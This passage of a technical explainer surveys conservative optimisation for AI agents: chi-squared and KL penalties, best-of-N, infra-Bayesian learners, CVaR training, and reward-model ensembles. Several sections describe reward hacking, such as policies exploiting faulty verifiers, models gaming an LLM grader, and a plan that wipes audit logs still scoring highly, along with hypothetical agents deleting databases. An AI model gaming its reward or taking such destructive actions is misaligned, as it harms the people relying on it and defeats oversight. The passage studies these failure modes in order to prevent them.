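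The KL and χ² penalties also produce different policies. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best density ratio for each action is max(0, (R − λ)/β), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Above λ, the ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the χ² penalty keeps every action at most 21 times as likely as under the trusted policy. With the same β, the limit under a KL penalty is e²⁰, about 485 million.

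In an example adapted from the paper, staff use a standard script worth 0.5 for half their jobs. Two rare scripts are each used once in 200 jobs. One is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, as is everything else. The data contain neither rare script, and the reward model mistakes one for the other. At the best β for this case, the KL-tuned agent scores about 0.08 less than always using the standard script would, and the chi-squared agent scores about 0.01 less. A strong KL penalty leaves too much probability on the worthless scripts, while a weak one puts too much on the wrong rare script.

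Huang and colleagues tested a practical version, χPO, on summarising posts. χPO adds a chi-squared term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to tune a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The figures are each model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
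| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods' best results were nearly equal, so χPO's main benefit here was that a bad choice of β did much less damage.

### Picking the best of N answers

Developers can also keep the model unchanged, draw N responses from it and return the one with the highest proxy reward. The probability of returning a particular response is at most the probability that it appears among the N draws, which is at most N times its probability under D. Best-of-N sampling therefore limits density ratios to N and has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but developers don't need to calculate the cutoff for the top share.

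Below are four rules for the clean-up plans, each with a largest density ratio of about 10 and an expected harm of about 10.

| Rule | Average space freed |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 950.5 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 20 | 933.8 |
| Best of 10 | 909.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 100 | 900.5 |

The quantilizer ranks first, as Taylor's second theorem guarantees. If the designer limits KL divergence instead, the tilted policy is best by definition, but best-of-N is very close. At the same KL divergence as best-of-10, about 1.4, the tilted policy frees 910.0 gigabytes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between reward and KL divergence and finds that best-of-N closely tracks it in experiments with language models.

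The guarantee weakens as N grows. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under D is ε, the selected response's expected error is at most ε√N, because a density ratio of at most N has an average square of at most N. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.16 for N = 10 and 0.5 for N = 100. Beyond N = 400 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss grows at this rate in some problems.

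Their alternative draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula, then accepts responses with probabilities proportional to max(0, (R − λ)/β). Drawing more responses brings the result closer to the same chi-squared policy without making the selection more extreme. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, with N = 8,192 and the best β, for four reward models in order of size.

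| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The cautious method helped most with the weakest reward model and lowered performance by ten percentage points with the largest. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers favour best-of-N, since their theory predicts that it is near-optimal on such tasks.

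### Which penalty to use in practice

Whether the KL penalty's weakness matters depends on how heavy the tails of real errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most reward distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 but create a KL divergence of 13.35, because the reference model was so unlikely to write it.

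*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its tests required specially constructed heavy-tailed rewards. It replaces KL with Rényi divergences of order α above 1. These approach KL as α falls to 1, are a function of chi-squared at α = 2, and approach the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, order α requires C^(α/(α−1)) to have a finite average, so a designer can choose the order to suit the tail. For the harm that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, any order above 1.5 is enough.

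The KL penalty can be insufficient even when tails are light. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatic checkers, notes that the penalty limits the size of a policy's change but not its direction. If the reference model exploits a faulty checker once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 from that model can exploit it up to 3.7% of the time.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to control the direction of training by steering it towards policies for which small changes hardly affect the reward, on the theory that the reward model is more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics tasks, and it stopped models from hacking a language model that graded their answers. The evidence is encouraging, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory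 assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

All these tests measure the tails of reward-model scores, so they provide little evidence about harms that the scores omit. An agent that deletes a database the payroll program still reads may earn an ordinary score, however many people go unpaid. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues note, and losses from failed computer systems may be too. A designer whose agent can cause such losses has good reason to limit density ratios directly, because the resulting guarantee requires only that average harm under the trusted policy be finite.

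## What does infra-Bayesianism add to risk measures?

A designer who limits density ratios needs a trusted policy to measure them against. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant for an agent that has to learn for itself in a world it cannot model exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for everything the agent might observe. Its usual guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this condition is unrealistic in the physical world, because any class of models that contained an exact description would be far too large to compute with.

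The problem is worse when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it. If both players use such a strategy, both of their assumptions are false.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. Suppose an agent reads an infinite sequence of bits, where a biased coin produces the even-numbered bits and another agent produces the odd-numbered ones. A hypothesis can specify the coin's bias and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. The hypothesis is then a set of distributions consistent with that bias, and the agent judges each plan by its lowest expected value across the set.

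### Measures with offsets

The theory works with values, so high is good. An infradistribution is a rule h that assigns a number to each uncertain value f and has these properties:

- Monotonicity: if f ≥ f′ in every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(f′).
- Concavity: h(λf + (1 − λ)f′) ≥ λh(f) + (1 − λ)h(f′), for any λ between 0 and 1.
- Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Two technical conditions keep h from changing too abruptly and from depending too much on remote outcomes.

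The same object has a second form, as a closed convex set of pairs (m, b). Here m is a measure, a list of non-negative weights on outcomes that need not sum to 1, and b is an offset of zero or more. The value of f is

h(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all pairs in the set,

where m(f) is the sum of the values weighted by m. The equivalence is a relative of the theorem that turns a convex risk measure into a worst case with a penalty. To compare the two, let ρ(Z) = −h(−Z). If every m in the minimum is a probability distribution Q, this gives

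ρ(Z) = the maximum of E_Q[Z] − b,

so the offset is the penalty c(Q).

| Infradistribution | Extra condition | Pairs that matter | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + ah(f), a ≥ 0 | distributions, offset 0 | coherent |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | distributions with offsets | convex, with ρ(0) = 0 |
| Homogeneous | h(af) = ah(f), a ≥ 0 | measures of any size, offset 0 | coherent except for translation invariance |
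| General | none | measures of any size with offsets | monotone and convex only |

Kosoy and Appel point out that crisp infradistributions match Walley's lower previsions and Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations, which they came across after developing their own version. So for a single choice, an agent with crisp or C-additive beliefs uses a risk measure that was already well known.

Most of what infra-Bayesianism adds is in the rows without translation invariance. If no measure in the set sums to more than 1, the infradistribution still satisfies the weaker inequality that El Karoui and Ravanelli proposed for uncertain interest rates. Appel interprets a total below 1 as a chance that the agent never faces the choice. Measures that sum to less than 1 arise whenever an agent learns something.

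### Keeping account of the branch that did not happen

When an ordinary Bayesian agent observes an event, it discards the outcomes that the event rules out and rescales the rest to sum to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the remaining weights as they are and moves the value of the discarded outcomes into the offset. If it observes the event E, each pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to E, b + the sum of g outside E, weighted by m).

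The function g gives the value the agent would have got if E had not happened. The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set to restore h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, which doesn't affect its choices.

This solves the problem of the unfamiliar program, which led the agent to make the backup whether the program reported "safe" or "danger". Suppose the agent planned to delete the database whatever the program reported, and the program now reports "safe". Expressed as a cost, the offset for each possible accuracy of the program is the expected cost of deleting the database after "danger".

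| Accuracy of the program | Weight on disaster | Weight on success | Offset from "danger" | Total if it deletes | Total if it backs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 5.99 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 3.00 | 5.99 | 7.12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 5.99 | 13.16 |

The worst total is 5.99 for deleting and 13.16 for backing up, so the agent deletes, as planned. The agent also follows its plan after "danger". Each total is the expected cost that the whole plan had before the report arrived, so the agent's ranking of its remaining options cannot reverse.

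In Siniscalchi's terms, the agent gives up its indifference to missed payoffs to guarantee that it will carry out its plans. It therefore has to remember what it would have done after reports it never received. Its beliefs also depend on its values, because computing the offset requires g. If g is the lowest possible value, the worst case tends to come from the distributions that made the observation least likely, and if g is the highest, from those that made it most likely. Kosoy and Appel consider the highest value more sensible for an agent that doesn't care what happens in the other branch.

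### Doubt about the world or a taste for safety

Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, has argued that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about some part of the environment, and an assumption that this part will turn out as badly as possible. The duality theorem shows that this interpretation is mathematically valid for any monotone, concave rule. But a reader objected that a set of distributions should "reflect reality". Suppose the agent suspects that the odd-numbered bits are slightly more likely to be 1. A risk-averse agent might make a small bet on 1, whereas an agent that treats those bits as completely unknown would never bet on them. A set of measures chosen to fit the small bet would describe the agent's behaviour rather than the bits.

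Kosoy replied that a crisp infradistribution is a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution is in the set. An agent with such a belief and utility linear in money does best to stake everything or nothing when offered one bet. Staking only part of its money requires a more general infradistribution. In Kosoy's example, one measure puts a weight of 3 on the outcome 0 and another puts a weight of 1 on the outcome 1. If an agent with half a dollar bets x on 1 at even odds, the value of the bet is the lower of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, which is highest at x = 0.25. The weight of 3 does not obviously represent any fact about the bits.

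Kosoy suggests reading a belief of this kind as a fuzzy property of the true distribution, with a guarantee that depends on what that distribution is. This reading is quite precise for a convex risk measure. Since ρ(Z) is never less than E_Q[Z] − c(Q), the expected cost is at most ρ(Z) + c(Q) if Q is the true distribution. The penalty c(Q), which the designer still has to choose, is therefore the amount by which the guarantee is allowed to weaken in that case.

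The better answer to the objection comes from learning. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each with its own infradistribution hᵢ and weight wᵢ, and values a plan at

h(f) = Σ wᵢhᵢ(f).

Infra-Bayesianism averages across hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. Kosoy describes this as assuming the worst only about what is unknowable, not what is merely unknown. For example, one hypothesis can leave the odd-numbered bits of a sequence open while another makes them more likely to be 1. Appel expects an agent with both hypotheses to bet on those bits occasionally and to stop if it keeps losing.

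Learning also affects Ben's and Ana's caution differently. Ben distrusted the company's data, while Ana was sure of the 1% rate but could not tolerate the loss. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses: the rate can be anything up to 20% each time, or it is always 1%. A million clean-ups with a 1% disaster rate are consistent with both. But Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner that does well under every hypothesis will earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. It must therefore learn to delete at once, at an average cost of 5.99, instead of making backups at 8.24. This would satisfy Ben but not Ana, so a designer who wants a learning agent to keep her kind of caution has to build it into the cost itself.

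An agent can still choose between plans when one of its hypotheses allows anything to happen. If that hypothesis has a weight of 5% and a worst-case loss of 500 for every plan, it adds 25 to each plan's loss and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if the hypothesis exempts one plan from the worst case. If leaving the database alone has a certain loss of 15 even under this hypothesis, while deletion has a loss of 0.95 × 5.99 + 25, or about 30.7, the agent does nothing. That could protect the payroll program without anyone having thought of it, but it could equally stop useful work. Somebody still has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be, and the method does not help if the agent's objective is wrong.

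### How fast such an agent can learn

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned these ideas into a learning problem with provable guarantees. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, or "arm", and sees the outcome. Here each arm has an unknown set of outcome distributions. In every round an adversary picks one distribution from the chosen arm's set, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret after T rounds is

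T × V* − its expected total reward,

where V* is the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm. The agent is competing with someone who knows the sets but not what the adversary will pick.

One of Kosoy's examples is an agent that sets traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but their split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably with the weather, the films on offer and the lights themselves. The agent can learn the average but never the split, so it chooses timings that work acceptably for the worst possible split.

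Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest V* and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it rule out hypotheses. The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within that hypothesis. Regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth.

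The proof assumes that each hypothesis fixes certain averages exactly, as with the total number of trips. Kosoy reports that the bounds are often poor for simple problems whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward. This is a problem for safety, where a natural hypothesis is that the disaster rate is at most 2%. The problem doesn't arise when there are only a few actions, because older algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve √T regret.

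Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper covers a much wider class of problems, including agents that act over several steps. Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis places bets against the market's current odds, and a true hypothesis makes money whenever the odds are far from anything it allows. Since the total wealth is fixed, no bettor can profit forever, so the odds must become accurate. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds overstate the reward.

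For robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a set of possible next-state distributions, the new regret bound is of order √(H²S³AT), for H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 in the new bound and 10,000 in the earlier one, although the new bound grows faster with the number of states. The agent learns the sets from experience, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

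#### Which versions a computer can run

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first of these learners that is both fast and achieves √T regret. It applies when actions and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. The agent scores an action x by

the minimum over outcomes y of r(x, y) + λp(x, y),

where r is the reward and p is small for outcomes that fit what the agent has seen. This has the same shape as a convex risk measure, a worst case with a penalty. But here the penalty makes the agent more optimistic, since it assumes that the adversary will mostly keep to its habits. If the adversary departs from them, the agent learns something new and updates p. Kosoy and Pathak's own version had a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

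Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the actions form a general polytope or replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a long list of distinct events. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so the difficulty comes from worst-case planning and more data would not remove it.

### Tests against Bayesian agents

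In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems in which the state does not change, and it stores only the corners of each set of measures. With a single measure, and therefore no ambiguity, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

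In the next test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chose both probabilities afresh each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per round than the better arm, while always pulling the first could earn 0.5 less. The Bayesian agents that did worse were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

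They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent left the open box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. Risk measures don't cover this case, because they take the distribution of costs as given, and here it depends on the agent's policy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result is not evidence about caution.

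The test most relevant to safety was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm but treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous. The Bayesian agents below always took the action with the highest expected reward.

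| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in the dangerous setting and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In the mostly safe setting, its caution greatly increased its regret. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With those numbers, a Bayesian that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm once it assigned risky worlds a probability above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test therefore depends on the Bayesian agent having a badly wrong prior,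 though designers who have never seen a catastrophe could easily choose one.

In the safe worlds, the agent pulled the worse arm in nearly every round. Only pulling the other arm could have shown that there was no trap, so the agent's caution kept it from learning that the caution was unnecessary.

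## How do agents trained with risk measures behave in experiments?

The infra-Bayesian agent missed the better arm because it never tried that arm. An agent trained to minimise CVaR can try the better plan hundreds of times without learning it, because the standard training method discards the agent's successful runs.

### Learning from the worst runs

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the minimum over m of m + E[max(Z − m, 0)]/q. CVaR is otherwise awkward to minimise, because changing the plan also changes which cases are the worst, and this formula removes that difficulty. Bäuerle and Ott's budget method is based on the formula, and Akella and colleagues also use it for the costs of robots.

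For immediate deletion of the database at q = 5%, m = 0 gives 119.8, m = 1 gives 100.8 and m = 50 gives 140. The minimum is at m = 1, which is the VaR. An agent can search for m while it improves its plan. After each sampled run, it raises m by 19 small steps if the cost exceeded m, and otherwise lowers m by one step. These changes balance when 5% of runs cost more than m.

Most learning agents are neural networks trained by policy gradients, which make actions more likely if good results followed them. In 2015, Aviv Tamar and colleagues adapted this method to CVaR. From N runs, the agent keeps the qN with the highest costs and estimates the gradient of CVaR as

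(1/(qN)) · Σᵢ (Zᵢ − VaR) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where i covers the runs it kept and t the steps of each run. The term ∇ log π is the change to the network that makes an action more likely. The agent moves the network in the opposite direction to the whole sum, so the actions in the costliest runs become less likely. Tamar and colleagues also covered other coherent measures, using the risk envelope. The agent finds the worst distribution in the envelope for its current policy and weights its runs accordingly. For CVaR, the worst share q of runs have a weight of 1/q and the rest have a weight of zero.

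Because of those zeros, the agent learns from only 20 of 400 runs when q = 5%. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that this method needs about 1/q times as much data as training on the average. Small batches also tend to miss rare disasters. A batch of 20 immediate deletions contains no disaster 82% of the time, and in those cases the agent estimates a CVaR of 1 instead of 100.8.

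### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues found a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. Their agent walks through a maze to a target worth 16 points and loses a point for each step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and takes away an average of 32 points when present. This route has the best average return, but a longer route around the zone has the best CVaR at q = 5%.

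During training with the 2015 method, the agent took the long route in up to half of the runs in a batch. None of these runs was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most batches, the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and all scored −32. The factor Zᵢ − VaR is then zero for every run the agent keeps, so the policy stops changing.

Longer training is unlikely to help. If a share β of runs, larger than q, ends in the same worst result, the chance of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most n · exp(−2N(β − q)²). With q = 5%, β = 25% and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is at most about one in 80 million. The training method is at fault, because the long route does have the best CVaR.

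Greenberg and colleagues' remedy starts training at q = 100% and gradually lowers q to its target, while a separate sampler makes dangerous conditions, such as the guard, more common. With both changes, the agent learned the long route. With only the gradual lowering of q, it learned the short route, and with only the sampler, it did not learn from its successful runs. The method requires designers to control the conditions in which the agent trains.

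They also tested it on a simulated car that had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver braked hard in about 4% of trips. At q = 1%, the new method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% and avoided the rare collisions. The 2015 method produced a car that stayed too far back, and its CVaR was worse than that of a car trained on the average cost. In a third task, the agent allocated servers to handle user requests. The 2015 method kept eight servers running at all times, while the new method kept five and added more when demand rose.

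### What caution costs

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. If the cap is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, that policy also has the best average capped return. This is equivalent to using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with m fixed at the right value. Nobody knows that value in advance, so the agent estimates it during training, subject to a minimum that the designer sets.

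Mead and colleagues trained six agents with each method in a version of the guarded maze that had no limit on step penalties. They also adapted PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, to learn from only the worst runs.

| Training method | Learned the long route | Learned the short route | Never learned to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
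| PPO on the worst runs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a road navigation task, PPO on the worst runs did about as well as return capping, but only with two of its eight training runs excluded. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of the main graph because the agents never learned to reach the goal.

In their betting game, an agent starts with 16 tokens and can bet in six rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning. An agent trained with the 2015 method learned to bet almost nothing. The next table compares several choices in this game, in a simpler maze and in a lunar lander simulation. Its figures are derived from the published rules of each task, and those for the lander show only the effect of a random bonus for landing on the right.

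| Task | Choice | Average return | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Bet everything each round | +252 | −16 |
| Betting | Bet a quarter each round | +21.0 | +1.2 |
| Betting | Bet an eighth each round | +8.7 | +1.2 |
| Betting | Bet nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Maze | Short route | 4 | −38 |
| Maze | Long route | −4 | −4 |
| Lander | Land on the right | +70 | −70 |
| Lander | Land on the left | 0 | 0 |

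In the maze and the lander, an agent has to give up average reward to protect itself. In the betting game, an agent that bets nothing gives up average reward and also does worse in bad games. Betting a quarter and betting an eighth have nearly the same CVaR, but betting a quarter gains more than twice as much on average. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm for picking the one with the highest average reward. An agent that optimizes only CVaR may choose one of the others and give up average reward for no extra protection.

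In the lander task, PPO trained on the worst runs learned to land on the left but remained very conservative and stopped improving. Return capping did better, but only when Mead and colleagues based the minimum cap on a policy trained for average return, which took another 400,000 simulation steps.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a second training signal, based on quantiles in the tail, that can use every run. In a similar maze, their agents reliably learned the long route, while agents trained with return capping did so only some of the time. In the lander task, theirs was the only method whose agents landed on the left nearly every time. However, in their version the bonus on the right averages zero, so avoiding it doesn't lower the average reward. The same is true of the noise in their third task, balancing a pendulum. The lander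 and pendulum tasks therefore test whether an agent can learn to avoid noise, but not how much average reward it gives up to do so.

Each of these agents faced random events with the same probabilities in training and testing. The simulator's reward was the true objective by definition, so the results provide no evidence about caution when the objective is wrong.

### Robots in unfamiliar conditions

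A robot trained in simulation also faces ambiguity, because the real world differs from the simulator. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a four-legged robot on simulated flat ground. Their method maximises the average return while pushing the CVaR above a threshold that adjusts as the robot improves. Since every run counts towards the average, the robot also learns from successful runs. At q = 25%, it learned more slowly than with ordinary PPO but ended with a similar average return in the training simulator.

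They then changed the physics, contacts, sensors and terrain in eight simulated settings, and tested a real robot on new ground. Under these disturbances, the risk-aware policy's average and tail returns were both nearly twice those of PPO. Queeney and Benosman's cautious agents also gained some average reward when the physics changed. CVaR's worst-case form may explain part of this, since some distributions in its risk envelope may resemble the new terrain.

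A cautious policy can be too slow on easy ground, so Zeng and Dixit train several policies with different values of q. The robot tries each one, then favours those with the highest upper estimate of average return, and finds the best within two minutes. Tuning q by trial and error is reasonable for a robot that can recover from a fall, but not for an agent that could delete a company's databases. The robot's reward is also a proxy. It is the sum of nine terms for things such as keeping to the commanded speed, and none of them covers damage to the robot's surroundings.

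Robots that move through crowds can freeze. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, note that a safety filter with a strict, fixed risk level may find no permitted movement when many people are nearby. In their system, a neural network proposes a movement, a risk level q and a safety margin. The filter then changes the movement as little as it can while satisfying

μ − k_q σ ≥ 0

for each nearby person and each type of motion that person might make. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a score that is negative when the robot approaches too fast for the distance between them. As in the bell-curve example for 1R2R, the multiple k_q is about 1.75 at q = 10%. At that level, the chance of a negative score is at most about 4%, so the filter is stricter than the nominal 10% suggests.

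Wang and colleagues report that their robot performed better overall than robots that relied on optimisation or learning alone, including in two kinds of conditions absent from training. But the formal guarantee assumes that the predicted motions are right, and it weakens whenever the network sets a more lenient q.

### Risk measures inside a language model

When a language model writes an answer, nearly all the randomness comes from its choice of tokens (words or parts of words), because the next state is certain once a token is picked. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies nested risk measures to these choices.

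Zhang and colleagues want to prevent harms that are rare but severe. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, limits the average harm of a model's answers. A model that does 1,000 units of harm once in 2,000 answers would satisfy an average limit of 1, although the average harm of its worst 5% of answers (the CVaR at 5%) is 10. Zhang and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF tends to produce evasive answers and refusals.

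Their method, RSA, tunes a model to be helpful and then tunes it again to be harmless. The second stage uses a form of DPO on pairs of answers that people have compared for harmlessness. For each answer, it also calculates

Σₜ Φ(log(π_r(z)/π(z))),

where π_r is the helpful model, π is the model in training, z is a possible next token drawn from π_r, and Φ is CVaR or the entropic measure. If Φ were a plain average, each term would be an ordinary KL divergence. With a tail average, large changes to a few rare tokens count for much more. Suppose the model cuts the probability of one token from 1% to 0.1% and raises all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.014, but the average over the 5% of cases with the largest log ratios is about 0.45.

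This ratio measures how far the model has changed, whether or not the change is harmful. Information about harm comes only from the human comparisons, so the risk measure acts on a proxy for harm. The derivation also replaces −Φ(X) with Φ(−X). The two are equal for an average but generally differ for CVaR and the entropic measure, so the proof does not establish that RSA minimises the intended risk.

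The method still improved some scores. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and tested how well it recognised harmful interactions involving injection attacks. RSA builds on SACPO, a two-stage method without a risk measure, while Ra-DPO is a one-stage method that uses a risk measure.

| Method | Harmful interactions flagged | Safe interactions passed | Mean of the two |
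|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 51.9% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 53.0% |
| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 72.5% | 36.5% | 54.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 60.9% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 65.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column. RSA with CVaR did best, but it still flagged half of the safe interactions. The test also measures only whether a model recognises danger, not whether its own actions are safe.

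Zhang and colleagues had the models answer 83 prompts designed to provoke harm, and another language model graded the answers. RSA's scores were competitive on average and varied less than those of other methods. But the test is too small to support the claim that RSA suppresses rare harms, because a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 83.

#### Taking the lowest of several scores

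Developers can also apply a risk measure to their uncertainty about the reward. They train several reward models, score each answer with all of them and use the lowest score. This is the worst-case risk measure, applied across reward models instead of outcomes. The trained models serve as the hypotheses about what people value, so developers don't have to write those hypotheses down.

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this kind of scoring greatly reduced overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement in their tests, so the "true" reward was itself a proxy. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members share some errors. This was true even of reward models that differed from the start of pretraining,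 though they worked better together than ones that differed only in their final tuning.

Even a modest overlap in errors matters when an agent considers many answers. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only 1 in 100,000 bad answers. If all five share a fifth of their errors, they all overrate about 1 in 50, and an agent that considers 100 bad answers has an 87% chance of finding at least one of these. Using the lowest of the five scores gives no protection against such an answer. If people compared the company's clean-up plans without ever considering the audit logs, all five reward models would probably give a high score to a plan that wipes the logs.
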